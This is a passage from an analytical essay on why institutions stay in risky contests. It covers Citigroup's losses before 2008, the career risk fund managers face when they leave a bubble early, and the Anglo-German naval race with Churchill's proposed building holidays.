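| Subprime and similar mortgages held for securitisation | $29.2 billion | $17.1 billion | 41 percent |
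| Leveraged loans | $22.1 billion | $16.3 billion | 26 percent |

The first two groups had lost $23.3 billion, four times as much as the leveraged loans. The comparison leaves out buyout loans Citigroup had already sold, some presumably at a loss, but it also leaves out many mortgage losses. Estimates of the bank's total losses on CDOs range from nearly $30 billion to the $50 billion in City A.M.'s *Citi tells how it lost $50bn*. Across all its businesses, Citigroup recorded about $130 billion of write-downs and credit losses between June 2007 and March 2010.

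The government rescued the bank three times. In October 2008 the Treasury bought $25 billion of its preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend. In November, after Citigroup's ordinary shares had fallen from $13.99 to $3.77 in less than three weeks, the Treasury put in another $20 billion, and the authorities agreed to cover most of the losses above $39.5 billion on a pool of more than $300 billion of assets. In February 2009 the Treasury announced a third rescue, which converted $25 billion of its preferred shares into ordinary ones and left the government owning a third of the company. Citigroup bought back $20 billion of preferred shares that December, and the Treasury sold its ordinary shares during 2010.

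Prince had therefore worried about the smaller danger. If staying in buyout lending for fear of losing ground had been Citigroup's only mistake, the bank would probably have had a bad year or two. Any explanation of why it needed a rescue has to account for the mortgage securities.

### Did competition lower standards?

The best evidence that rivals push careful lenders into worse loans is in Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2008). *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* examined records of more than 50 million mortgage applications and compared American metropolitan areas. It measured lending standards by the share of applications that lenders refused, after allowing for differences between borrowers and between local economies. When large new lenders entered an area, the banks already there became less strict. Standards also fell more where lending and house prices had risen faster, and where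 lenders sold more of their mortgages on to investors.

Prince's argument predicts this, and it fits Bowen's account of why Citigroup bought loans with little proof of income. The study cannot show that entry alone caused the decline, because new lenders may have chosen places where a boom was already loosening standards. In their 2012 journal article, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues put more weight on borrowers' growing demand for credit. Refusal rates were lower where demand had grown faster, and lenders there paid less attention to the size of a loan relative to the borrower's income.

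The study also concerns banks making home loans, but most of Citigroup's trouble came from CDO slices that it kept. Pressure from rivals was weaker in that business. Citigroup wrote more liquidity puts than anyone, and only a few other institutions wrote them on a large scale, among them the insurer AIG and the French banks BNP and Société Générale. Bank of America, a direct competitor, wrote only small amounts until shortly before the crash. If competition had required the puts, most of Citigroup's rivals would have needed them too.

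Leaving the CDO business would also have cost Citigroup little of its income. Wilmarth cites a report that the business earned it $500 million in 2005. Prince put the company's annual revenues at $80 billion to $100 billion, so CDOs brought in roughly half of one percent. They mattered more to the investment bank, which Prince was counting on for growth, but giving them up would have done Citigroup far less damage than he feared from leaving buyout lending.

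However, the trade in CDOs would have continued without Citigroup. AIG, which had insured many of the super-senior slices, began to withdraw from insuring subprime CDOs in 2006. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission thought the market might have ended naturally then. Instead, Citigroup and other banks that arranged the deals kept more of the risk themselves.

### Did the bankers think they were safe?

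Thomas Maheras, who helped run Citigroup's investment bank, gave the simplest explanation for this when he testified that everybody at the bank had believed the super-senior slices to be among the safest securities on the market (Maheras, 2010). Prince recalled Maheras telling him that Citigroup would never lose a penny on them. He also recalled the bank's chief risk officer, David Bushnell, saying that house prices would have to fall by 30 percent nationwide before the CDOs caused any problem.

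These men had an obvious reason to say afterwards that nobody could have known, so what they did with their own money would be better evidence. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), the economists Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong studied this for people in similar jobs. They traced the homes that 400 mid-level managers in securitisation bought and sold from 2000 to 2010, and compared the managers with 400 lawyers and 400 stock analysts, who were also well paid but had no special knowledge of mortgages.

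If the managers had known a crash was coming, they should have sold homes before it, or at least avoided buying second homes and moving to more expensive ones. They did neither, and some groups of managers bought more aggressively than the lawyers and analysts did between 2004 and 2006. The economists concluded that the managers had shown no awareness of a bubble and that incentives alone could not explain the crisis.

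A home is not purely an investment, so someone with a large bonus may buy a bigger house despite worrying about prices. The study also provides no direct evidence about chief executives. Still, its findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that the people packaging mortgages generally knew the loans were doomed.

Citigroup's behaviour also points to optimism. In September 2007, with the subprime market already in turmoil, it bought the wholesale lending business of Argent, a large subprime lender, and closed it early the next year. Prince can hardly have feared losing subprime business to rivals when so many of them wanted to get out.

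But the bank's losses were partly foreseeable. By 2006 some analysts and investors had worked out that top-rated slices of many CDOs would start to lose money if house prices fell by just 4 percent nationally. That October, Citigroup's financial control staff criticised the pricing of the liquidity puts for ignoring the risk that investors would stop buying the commercial paper and leave the bank to find $25 billion in cash. The Securities and Exchange Commission later alleged that senior management had known of the puts and the super-senior holdings by April 2007, five months before Prince and Rubin said they learned of them. Citigroup paid $75 million to settle that case, and the regulator brought no charges against either man.

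### Pay and the expectation of rescue

People who earn a lot from believing something may not look hard for reasons to doubt it. Maheras received $34 million in salary and bonus in 2006, and the two heads of the CDO business received $7.4 million each. Citigroup paid the traders for completing deals, regardless of any later losses. According to an internal document, the traders had an incentive to underprice the liquidity puts because doing so helped them sell more CDOs and collect more fees.

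The fees were small compared with the possible loss. On a $1 billion CDO, the bank earned at most $16 million from a $10 million fee and three years of payments for the put. If it then had to buy the commercial paper and lost even 2 percent, the $20 million loss would exceed its earnings, but a trader who had already been paid a bonus would keep it.

Risk managers could have stopped this, but they tended to accommodate growth. Barnes (2010), who oversaw trading risk at Citigroup, testified that his department generally set limits according to each business's goals. Bushnell admitted that his staff had approved higher limits for growing businesses.

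In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz tested whether banks had done badly because their chief executives' pay encouraged gambling. For nearly a hundred American banks, they compared the chief executive's shares, options and bonus in 2006 with the bank's performance through the crisis. Banks whose leaders had more to gain from a rising share price did no better than others, and by some measures did worse. Larger cash bonuses and option awards did not predict worse results.

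The chief executives also did not sell their shares before the crash. They lost about $30 million each on average, although the median loss was closer to $5 million. Someone who expected a disaster and cared only about money would have sold. This is evidence against the theory that bank leaders knowingly wrecked their companies for a bonus, but it does not rule out that motive among the traders below them, whose pay the study did not examine.

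It also makes an expected government rescue a poor explanation of what Prince did. The rescues protected Citigroup's depositors and lenders, but its shareholders lost most of their money. The belief that Washington would step in may still have made people willing to lend to Citigroup cheaply. A member of the panel overseeing the rescues argued this in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 111-472*, though by then the government had already shown that it would save the bank. Cheap borrowing makes a risky plan easier to carry out, whatever the reason for adopting it.

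### Banks that held back

JPMorgan Chase faced the same investors and rivals as Citigroup. In October 2006 its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, noticed that more subprime borrowers were falling behind on their payments and told the head of the bank's securitisation business to cut its subprime holdings. JPMorgan sold more than $12 billion of subprime mortgages, according to a 2008 article by Shawn Tully in *Fortune*. It had also largely stayed out of mortgage CDOs. Gillian Tett's *Fool's Gold* (2009) reports that JPMorgan's bankers could not see how rivals made money on CDOs unless those rivals were keeping the super-senior risk.

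JPMorgan gave up fees that Citigroup went on collecting, but it did not suffer the exodus that Prince predicted for a bank that stopped. It made a profit of about $15 billion in 2007 and nearly $6 billion in 2008, when Citigroup lost $27.7 billion. JPMorgan was also strong enough to take over the failing investment bank Bear Stearns, though it lost heavily on some of its own home loans.

However, JPMorgan, though famously cautious, stayed in the business that Prince was talking about. In June 2007 it was one of the three biggest banks in leveraged loans, alongside Citigroup and Bank of America. Its experience shows that a large bank could refuse the most dangerous mortgage securities and keep its staff and clients, but not that Prince was wrong about buyout loans.

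Goldman Sachs is a weaker example of restraint. In December 2006, after its mortgage traders lost money several days in a row, senior executives decided to reduce the firm's exposure. Goldman then began to bet that the mortgage market would fall. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2011 that these bets had earned the firm $3.7 billion in 2007, though losses elsewhere in its mortgage business offset much of this. Meanwhile, it kept selling mortgage securities to clients, and in 2010 it paid $550 million to settle a charge that it had misled investors in one CDO. Goldman protected itself by passing the risk to others, so it did not have to give up the clients or the fees.

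Toronto-Dominion, a Canadian bank, did leave. Its chief executive, Ed Clark, announced in 2005 that it would close much of its business in complex securities, and later said that a bank should not sell products its leaders did not understand. Toronto-Dominion gave up that business's income and many of its specialists, but the rest of the bank kept growing. In its 2008 financial year it earned 3.8 billion Canadian dollars, while the Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce, a domestic rival with large holdings tied to American mortgages, lost about 2.1 billion.

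Toronto-Dominion could leave more easily than Citigroup because it earned most of its money from ordinary customers in Canada and had never led the market in these securities. Citigroup had a large consumer bank too, but Prince had promised investors growth from its trading and investment banking.

Departures from Citigroup also give some reason to doubt Prince's prediction that the bank would lose people if it became more cautious. It was already losing experienced people because it was taking too much risk. Wilmarth reports that a senior bond trader and the bank's three top bond salesmen left between 2004 and 2007 because they disagreed with Maheras's trading strategies.

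The banks that cut back were also lucky in their timing. JPMorgan and Goldman did so less than a year before the market collapsed, so they watched their rivals profit for only a few months. Toronto-Dominion cut back about two years before the collapse, and neither Clark nor anyone else could have known in 2005 that it would come so soon.

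## What does leaving a bubble early cost?

Investors who leave a bubble early often wait much longer for prices to fall than JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs did, and some lose their clients or jobs before that happens.

John Maynard Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), explained why a professional might prefer to stay in a bubble. An investor who ignores the crowd looks rash to the committees and boards that oversee him. If he succeeds, they still think him rash, and if he fails for a while, which is very likely, they show him little mercy. So, Keynes wrote, "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". The danger that a manager will lose his job or his clients for being right too early is called career risk.

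Keynes also compared professional investing to musical chairs, 71 years before Prince made a similar comparison. The players enjoy the game even though they know some will have no seat when the music stops. The comparison describes a different reason for staying in a bubble, which is the hope of selling to somebody else in time. A manager who fears dismissal and one who hopes to sell first may hold the same shares, but protecting their jobs would change only the first one's behaviour.

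### Being wrong in company

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed how a manager who cares about his reputation can rationally copy others and ignore what he knows. The model assumes that skilled managers tend to see the same evidence, while unskilled ones see only noise. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) summarised the idea as managers sharing the blame when they make the same mistake.

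Suppose half of all managers are skilled. The skilled ones all get the same signal about the market, and it is right three-quarters of the time. The unskilled ones get signals that are no better than a coin toss. Employers see what two managers did and how it turned out. Assuming that each followed his own signal, they work out the chance that the second manager is skilled.

| Second manager's decision | Chance he is skilled if he agreed with the first | Chance he is skilled if he disagreed |
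|---|---|---|
| Proved right | 64 percent | 50 percent |
| Proved wrong | 50 percent | 17 percent |

In this example, two skilled managers never disagree, so disagreement suggests that at least one of them is unskilled. Employers suspect the second manager if he alone is wrong, but if both are wrong, they may both be skilled and unlucky. His reputation is the same whether he agrees with the first manager and is wrong or disagrees and is right, and he never gains by saying that the first manager has made a mistake, however confident he is of it.

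Real employers might guess that the manager was copying and give him less credit for agreeing. But herding may arise under more conditions than Scharfstein and Stein thought. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers in the same model would generally herd even if skilled ones did not see the same evidence.

In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999), the economists Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison looked for career risk among 453 people who ran American share funds between 1992 and 1994. They counted a manager as terminated if he lost his fund and did not move to a job managing more money. This happened to 15.5 percent of managers a year, though some probably left by choice. Doing ten percentage points worse than average raised the risk of termination by about 7 points for a manager aged 44, the average age, and by 14 points for one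 aged 34.

Holding an unusual portfolio carried its own risk, whatever the results. If a 35-year-old manager's mix of industries was well outside the norm, his chance of termination rose by an extra 4.5 percentage points when he trailed the market. It rose by 2 points even when he beat the market, though this figure could be due to chance. Younger managers held more conventional portfolios than older ones.

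This fits Keynes's remark, but fund companies may have a better reason to punish unusual choices. They sell each fund as a particular kind of investment, and clients who bought a growth fund can reasonably complain if the manager turns it into something else.

### Clients who leave before the bet pays

A manager with a patient employer may still have impatient clients. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) studied specialists who use other people's money to bet that a wrong price will correct itself. The clients cannot judge the bet, so they judge the manager by his recent results.

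In their numerical example, an asset is certain to be worth $1 eventually, but frightened sellers have pushed its price down to 90 cents. The specialists put all their money into it. If the panic worsens, the price falls to about 76 cents and they lose 15 percent. For every dollar they lose, their clients withdraw another 20 cents. Anyone who buys at 76 cents and waits will make 31 percent, compared with 11 percent for buying at 90 cents, but the specialists have to sell some of the asset to repay their clients.

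The clients are acting reasonably, because they cannot tell whether the manager was unlucky or incompetent, and a loss is some evidence of incompetence. The same problem affects a manager who bets that an overpriced share will fall. If the price rises further, the bet becomes more attractive, but he has less money to make it with. Shleifer and Vishny add that a manager who foresees this will bet less from the start.

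### A manager who expects a crash within three years

How much a fund manager loses by leaving a bubble early depends on how many times clients and employers judge the manager before the crash. Suppose a manager is sure that shares will crash within three years and thinks each year is equally likely. Before the crash, shares gain 15 percent a year and cash earns 5 percent. In the year of the crash, shares lose 40 percent, and anyone who still holds them moves into cash afterwards.

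Suppose a fund manager leaves the bubble now and trails his rivals by ten percentage points every year until the crash. Based on Chevalier and Ellison's figures, his risk of losing his job rises from about 16 percent a year to about 30 percent.

| Year of crash | Client's $100 after three years if he leaves | Client's $100 after three years if he stays | Chance he still has his job at the crash if he leaves | Chance he still has his job at the crash if he stays |
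|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $116 | $66 | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Second | $116 | $72 | 70 percent | 84 percent |
| Third | $116 | $79 | 49 percent | 71 percent |

The client does much better if the manager leaves, whichever year the crash comes, but the manager is more likely to keep his job if he stays. When the crash comes, he will lose 40 percent like his rivals, so an employer who compares him with them will see nothing unusual.

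On average, the manager has a 73 percent chance of still having his job at the crash if he leaves the bubble early and an 85 percent chance if he stays. Leaving is therefore worthwhile for him if being proved right makes the job about 16 percent more valuable, perhaps through a bonus or new clients. If he knew the crash would come in the third year, the job would have to become 44 percent more valuable. Greater job security might not provide much of this reward, because Chevalier and Ellison found that a young manager's risk of losing his job fell steeply as his results improved from poor to average, but fell little further once he beat the market.

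These costs are real but hardly ruinous. They would be higher in a severe bubble, where those who leave can trail those who stay by far more than ten points a year. The most highly priced technology stocks almost doubled between the end of September 1999 and February 2000.

The manager might also be wrong about the date. If the crash came only in the eighth year, his clients would have done better to stay in shares throughout, even after losing 40 percent. So clients are not always wrong to lose patience with a manager who leaves very early.

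### Hoping to sell in time

A manager with no boss or clients to answer to might still stay in a bubble. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) describes a market in which professional investors discover one after another that prices are too high. None knows whether he found out early or late. The bubble bursts only when enough of them have sold or when it reaches its maximum size, so an investor who sells alone gives up further gains and has no effect on the price. Each therefore waits a while before selling, and the bubble can keep growing even when all of them know about it.

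Investors do not necessarily sell when many of them think prices are too high. Shiller surveyed investors after the October 1987 crash and found that both buyers and sellers had generally thought the market was overvalued beforehand (*Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash*).

Suppose the 34-year-old is now investing his own money, and let *q* be the chance of a crash in the coming year. Shares return 15(1 − *q*) − 40*q* percent on average, and cash returns 5 percent. Shares are better only if *q* is below 10/55, or about 18 percent. He puts the chance at one in three, so he should sell his shares and hold cash.

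But suppose he believes he can sell early in the crash and lose only 10 percent. Shares are then the better choice whenever *q* is below 40 percent, so he stays for the first year. If there is no crash that year, the chance of one in the second year rises to one half, and he leaves. Fear of dismissal plays no part in this decision. But many of his rivals may be planning the same exit, and in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model only some of them can sell before the price falls.

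Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, found that hedge funds behaved much as this theory predicts. These lightly regulated funds for wealthy clients and institutions are free to bet on falling prices. The two economists used the quarterly filings of 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. When the technology market peaked in March 2000, these managers had 31 percent of their share portfolios in highly priced technology stocks, which made up only 21 percent of the market. The filings leave out bets on falling prices, so the economists also studied the funds' returns and found that such bets had not cancelled out the technology holdings.

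The managers were also good at selling in time. Their average stake in a technology company was largest, at 0.54 percent, one quarter before the company's stock peaked. It had fallen to 0.40 percent by the end of the quarter in which the price peaked, and it kept falling. The technology stocks they chose beat similar stocks by about 4.5 percentage points in the following quarter. Three years of data cannot rule out luck, but the pattern suggests the managers knew prices were too high and were trying to profit from the rise. A manager who only wanted to avoid standing out would have had no reason to hold more technology stock than its share of the market.

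An investor can also have both motives, as Stanley Druckenmiller, the chief investment officer of Soros Fund Management, may have had in 1999. He said the firm had called the end of the internet bubble too early that year. In the third quarter, it raised the technology share of its portfolio from less than 20 percent to about 60 percent. Druckenmiller may have bought because he feared falling behind, because he expected to sell in time, or both. The firm's Quantum Fund then did well and attracted new money, but he was still heavily invested when prices fell. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said, referring to the last inning of a baseball game. He resigned in April 2000.

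### Four investors who were early

Julian Robertson refused to buy internet stocks. He had built Tiger Management into a $20 billion firm, and he told his investors that internet companies were dangerously overvalued, according to Euro2day's *Tiger Cub funds hit in tech-led stock slide*. Tiger sold almost all its technology shares in 1999. Brunnermeier and Nagel recount that in October of that year it made clients wait six months instead of three to withdraw money, but one of its main funds still lost about a quarter of its assets to withdrawals in the last three months of the year. Robertson announced in March 2000 that he would close Tiger, just as technology stocks began to fall.

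Tiger had also lost heavily on other investments, including a bet against the Japanese yen in 1998, so refusing to buy technology stocks was only one of its problems. Omega Advisors, another large hedge fund firm, also held few technology stocks but survived.

Tony Dye was the chief investment officer of Phillips & Drew, a London firm that managed pension money. In the mid-1990s, when the FTSE 100 index was at about 4,000, he began warning that British shares were too expensive, and he moved a large part of his clients' money into cash. The index reached 6,930 at the end of 1999. By then the firm's results were among the worst in its industry and pension funds were leaving. Dye left in early March 2000, shortly before technology stocks peaked. Three years later the index fell below 3,300, lower than when he began warning.

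Jeremy Grantham recalled in his 2021 letter *Waiting for the Last Dance* that his firm, GMO, sold much of its American stock in late 1997, when prices passed 21 times company earnings, the level they had reached in 1929. Prices then rose to 35 times earnings. Grantham kept his job, but GMO lost half of its business in asset allocation, which is dividing clients' money among shares, bonds and other investments. It more than made up its investment losses when the market fell.

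Michael Burry's fund, Scion Capital, began betting against the American housing bubble in 2005. It bought credit default swaps, contracts that required regular premiums and would pay out if mortgage bonds failed. Michael Lewis reports in *The Big Short* (2010) that Scion lost 18 percent in 2006, while American shares rose by more than 10 percent. Investors demanded their money back, and some threatened to sue, but Burry refused to release the part invested in the swaps. From its opening in November 2000 to June 2008, the fund returned 489 percent after fees, compared with about 2 percent for the American stock market. Many of his investors left anyway, and he closed the fund in 2008.

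These four cases make leaving early look wiser than it usually is. They are famous because prices eventually fell, and people who leave a market that keeps rising for another ten years do not become famous.

### What helps a manager to leave

Burry saved his bet by refusing to return the money. Robertson made his clients wait longer to withdraw theirs, but only after they had begun to leave, and six months was too short. Other hedge funds agree on withdrawal limits in advance. Shleifer and Vishny mention funds that lock in their clients' money for one to three years, and closed-end funds, whose investors can sell their shares to someone else but cannot withdraw money from the fund. These arrangements give a manager time, which is especially useful in a bubble because prices eventually fall. Time is less useful in a contest for first place because the winner may keep the prize.

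Most clients dislike being locked in because they might be stuck with a bad manager. Lockups also don't remove career risk, since the manager still has to attract new clients. *Hedge Funds Signaling and Optimal Lockup* estimated, from a model that accounts for lockups, that the average new manager gives up 1.46 percentage points of return a year to build a reputation, falling to 0.8 points among managers who survive the first year.

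Borrowing makes waiting harder because a lender can demand repayment as soon as the assets that secure the loan lose value, even if a fund's clients have agreed to wait. Keynes advised investors who ignore short-term prices to keep larger reserves and borrow little, if at all.

Patient owners also help. GMO belonged to its own partners, so Grantham had no parent company that could replace him when half of that business left, whereas Phillips & Drew belonged to the Swiss bank UBS. A long record should also make clients more patient, and *Career Concerns, Short Termism, and Real Options* found that a few experienced, skilled managers take long-term bets while newcomers favour short-term ones. But Robertson and Dye both had long records, and their clients still left.

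A clear mandate, meaning an agreement about what a manager may do with clients' money, can protect him when he leaves a bubble or make it harder for him to leave. Jeff Vinik ran Fidelity's Magellan fund, which its investors expected to hold shares. In 1996 he moved part of it into cash and bonds, and it trailed the market by six percentage points. His overall record was outstanding, but he left after heavy criticism. Chevalier and Ellison report that The New York Times attributed his trouble less to the poor result than to "how he did it". Clients would have had less reason to object if the fund had told them beforehand that it would hold cash when its manager thought shares were too expensive. But even a clear mandate does not stop clients from withdrawing their money if they are free to do so. Robertson told his investors plainly what he would not buy, and they still withdrew billions.

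None of this would persuade a manager who hopes to sell in time. Locking in his clients' money might even encourage him to stay longer, since he would have less to fear from a bad quarter. Making him bear the losses would help more, for example by holding back his bonus for several years. Citigroup did the opposite with its CDO traders. A public signal might also work. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, even unimportant news can burst a bubble if it leads enough investors to sell at once. An order from a regulator could have a similar effect.

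Unlike Robertson, Prince was already protected from withdrawals, because Citigroup's shareholders could sell their shares but could not take their money out of the bank. He feared losing his staff instead, and no agreement with investors could have made them stay.

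## Could the naval powers have stopped, and why did one agreement hold?

Britain and Germany both said they kept building warships before 1914 because they feared losing a war if they stopped, whereas a fund manager who leaves a bubble early may lose clients. The two governments never agreed on a limit. In February 1922, however, Britain signed a treaty with the United States, Japan, France and Italy that stopped nearly all battleship building for more than a decade. The weapons were much the same in both cases, so the different outcomes must be mostly due to what the governments wanted.

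### A fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's

In 1898 and 1900 the Reichstag, the German parliament, passed laws committing Germany to build a large battle fleet, and it later amended them to enlarge the fleet further. Germany was to have 38 battleships, 20 armoured cruisers, 38 small cruisers and 144 destroyers by 1920, according to an answer to the House of Commons in Hansard (1910), the record of British parliamentary debates.

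Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's Imperial Navy Office, planned this fleet for use against Britain. He wanted two large warships for every three British ones, as Bönker (2015) explains in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*. Under his "risk theory", a fleet of that size could do so much damage that Britain, even if it won, would be too weak to face its other rivals, France and Russia. He therefore expected Britain to avoid a fight and accept Germany as an equal world power.

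Seligmann (2016), in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage*, gives the calculation behind Tirpitz's plan. Britain would need at least 90 battleships to be certain of beating Germany's 60, and Tirpitz thought, wrongly, that it could neither pay for that many nor find the crews. His theory also relied on Britain fearing what France and Russia might do after a battle with Germany, but Britain had less reason to fear this once it settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907.

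### How HMS Dreadnought reset the count

In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with ten heavy guns, where most earlier ones had four, and turbine engines that made it faster. Older battleships could not fight it on equal terms. Britain had many more of these older ships than Germany, so it lost much of its lead when people began to count only the new type, which they called "dreadnoughts". The Spectator (1908), a British weekly, said it would be fatal to count this way, since Britain still had a powerful older fleet. But that fleet was ageing, and Britain and Germany started almost level in the new ships. Keeping to the old design would not have preserved Britain's lead for long, because the United States and Japan were already working on similar ships.

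The new type was expensive for Germany too, which had to enlarge the Kiel Canal so that its biggest ships could pass between the Baltic and the North Sea. Tirpitz built them anyway, under a 1906 law that provided for three large ships a year and a 1908 law that raised this to four a year for the next four years.

Britain was slowing its naval building at the time. The Liberal government that took office in December 1905 wanted to spend less on arms, and in 1908 it ordered only two dreadnoughts. Over three years Germany laid down eleven large ships to Britain's eight, according to The Spectator (1909). This was only a weak test of unilateral restraint, because Britain still had a much larger fleet. But if Germany had been building only because Britain was, it should have slowed down too.

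### The scare of 1909

In late 1908 the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, learned that Germany had promised contracts for new dreadnoughts months ahead of its published timetable. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* compares what British officials feared with what the Germans were doing.

| Dreadnoughts by spring 1912 | Number |
|---|---|
| Germany, on its published timetable | 13 |
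| Germany, if it had speeded up | 17 |
| Germany, at its fastest | 21 |
| Britain, without a larger programme | 18 |
| Germany, actual number | 10 |

A dreadnought's heavy guns and turrets took longer to make than its hull, so British officers had been watching the Krupp gun works at Essen, which was growing by about five acres a year. Visitors from Argentina told the Admiralty that about a hundred large naval guns were nearing completion there. They also said one German ship had already been under construction for four months, although the official order was not due for another month.

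The Admiralty was right about the contracts. In March 1909 Tirpitz admitted that he had promised two ships to their builders the previous autumn, but said he had done so only to get a better price. Neither ship entered service early. German yards needed 36 to 40 months to complete a large ship, partly because a single industrial group made nearly all the armour and often delivered it late. British officers had toured the excellent yards and gun shops but knew little about these delays.

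The British had also stopped believing Tirpitz, who had always denied ordering ships ahead of the timetable. A Foreign Office clerk wrote that what mattered was not what the Germans said but "what they can do when the need arises". This is an example of the security dilemma, because the British could not tell from an early contract whether Tirpitz wanted a lower price or a head start.

Some historians have suspected the Admiralty of exaggerating the danger to get more money. Seligmann argues that its leaders believed their figures. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, had come from the Treasury with a reputation for cutting costs, and he risked his career by asking for more ships. Arms makers did have a motive to spread alarm. H. H. Mulliner, who managed a British gun company, sent the government reports of Krupp's expansion, but the Admiralty wanted confirmation from an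 unbiased source.

The Admiralty asked for six new dreadnoughts. David Lloyd George, the finance minister, and Winston Churchill, then trade minister, thought four were enough, while crowds and opposition politicians demanded eight. The government budgeted for four and listed four more as possible additions, as McKenna explained in Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy*. In July 1909 he announced that Britain would build those too. Churchill later joked that the Cabinet had been offered four or six and compromised on eight. He also noted that five of the eight were not ready until the supposed danger had passed.

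For 1910–11 McKenna asked Parliament for £40.6 million, a total he called "gigantic" (Hansard, 1910). Between 1908 and 1912 Britain launched 29 large warships and Germany 17, according to Maurer (2014), a historian at the US Naval War College. In the process, Germany's naval budget nearly doubled and Britain's rose by more than 40 percent. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battle cruisers in service or under construction. Germany had 26, or 58 percent of the British total, short of the 67 percent Tirpitz had wanted.

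### The Haldane mission

In January 1912 the financier Sir Ernest Cassel took a British proposal to Berlin. Under its terms, Germany would accept British superiority at sea and would not enlarge its naval programme. In return, Britain would not obstruct German colonial expansion, and each country would promise not to join aggressive plans against the other. Cassel came back with a friendly letter from the emperor, Wilhelm II, and an outline of another German navy bill.

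The British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin in February to see whether the Germans would drop or delay the bill. Tirpitz had wanted to start three dreadnoughts a year instead of two from 1912 to 1917, but the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, and others warned that this would push Germany towards war with Britain, according to Mental Floss. The compromise still added three ships over six years and raised the number of battleships kept ready for action year-round from 17 to 25.

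Churchill, who had taken over the navy in October 1911, worked out a response in which Britain would build 21 large ships over six years if Germany built the 12 it had planned, and 27 if Germany built 15. Britain would therefore add six ships in response to three extra German ones, leaving Germany relatively weaker than if it had kept to its original plan.

The talks also failed over what Britain would promise in return. Germany first asked each country to observe "at least a benevolent neutrality" if the other went to war, according to a semi-official German account reported in *German Diplomacy*. Britain offered only to make no unprovoked attack. It wanted to spend less on the naval race, but it cared more about keeping France's friendship and feared that a broader promise would leave France to face Germany alone. The thesis *Anglo-German Relations Prior to the Great War* points out that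 the British still refused after Bethmann Hollweg made the pledge depend on who was the aggressor.

### Churchill's building holiday

On 18 March 1912 Churchill told Parliament that Britain would build two ships for every one that Germany added to its programme. He also proposed that if Germany cancelled the three large ships it planned for 1913, Britain would cancel five. Neither country would need to sign anything, because each published its programme and could see whether the other had kept its word.

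Britain promised to stop if Germany stopped, but it never paused first to see whether Germany would follow. The German emperor replied politely that such an arrangement was possible only between allies, and Germany gave no official answer.

Churchill made two more offers in 1913. In October he proposed that Britain drop four ships and Germany two, which he said would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years. But The Spectator (1913) reported that he excluded ships connected with Canada, which had proposed to pay for three dreadnoughts, and anything Britain might need in the Mediterranean. *A Naval Holiday*, a newspaper report, said German naval experts called the plan one-sided because of these exceptions.

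They had a point. The table shows how another year of building would have changed the balance between the two countries, starting from the ships they had in service or under construction when war broke out.

| What happens in the next year | German ships | British ships | German share of British strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country adds ships | 26 | 45 | 58 percent |
| Germany adds two and Britain four | 28 | 49 | 57 percent |
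| Germany adds none and Britain adds only the three Canadian ships | 26 | 48 | 54 percent |

A complete holiday would have left Germany slightly better off than continuing to build, and would have saved it money, but a holiday with the Canadian exception would have left it worse off. Germany could have asked Churchill to drop the exception but never did. According to the newspaper report *Britain and Germany*, Bethmann Hollweg told the Reichstag in April 1913 that the proposal was a great step forward and that Germany would wait for details. Maurer writes that German leaders were privately trying to stop Churchill from raising the subject again. In February 1914 Tirpitz said that Germany would refuse even a formal offer.

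Tirpitz privately feared that the idea of a naval holiday was becoming popular. The Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases, had become the largest party in the Reichstag in 1912, and he complained in 1913 that the mood there was no longer so unfavourable to a holiday. He also worried that a holiday would put shipyard workers out of a job.

Churchill also had domestic motives. Many Liberals disliked naval spending, and he admitted that a German refusal would help him overcome their objections. Bönker dismisses the talk of naval holidays after 1912 as propaganda. Maurer thinks Churchill meant it. The German ambassador in London thought so too, and reported at the time that Churchill considered the plan entirely practicable. In May 1914 Churchill wanted to discuss it with Tirpitz in person, along with limits on the size of ships and mutual inspections of shipyards. His colleagues stopped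 him from going because the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, did not want him to conduct diplomacy. An offer can be useful propaganda and still be worth accepting, and Germany could have found out whether this one was without giving up much.

### Germany turns back to its army

By then Germany was losing interest in the race. Critics in and outside the government argued that Britain could always outspend Germany and that the army should come first. Russia and France were strengthening their armies, and in April 1913 Bethmann Hollweg introduced a bill for a large expansion of Germany's own. The German government had trouble getting new taxes through the Reichstag to raise the money, whereas Britain had introduced higher taxes in 1909 that paid for both warships and pensions.

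German shipbuilding slowed from four large ships a year to two or three. The Spectator reported that Churchill told Parliament in March 1913 that the two governments practically agreed on the relative size of their navies for the next few years, though they had not struck a bargain. In the spring of 1914 the emperor wanted still more ships, but even Tirpitz thought that building them would only help Churchill to stay ahead. Bethmann Hollweg resisted their requests for more naval money that spring.

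So Germany slowed its naval building without a treaty, because it had lost the race and needed the money for its army. Holding back for those reasons was much easier than giving up a contest Germany might still have won.

### Was either side trapped?

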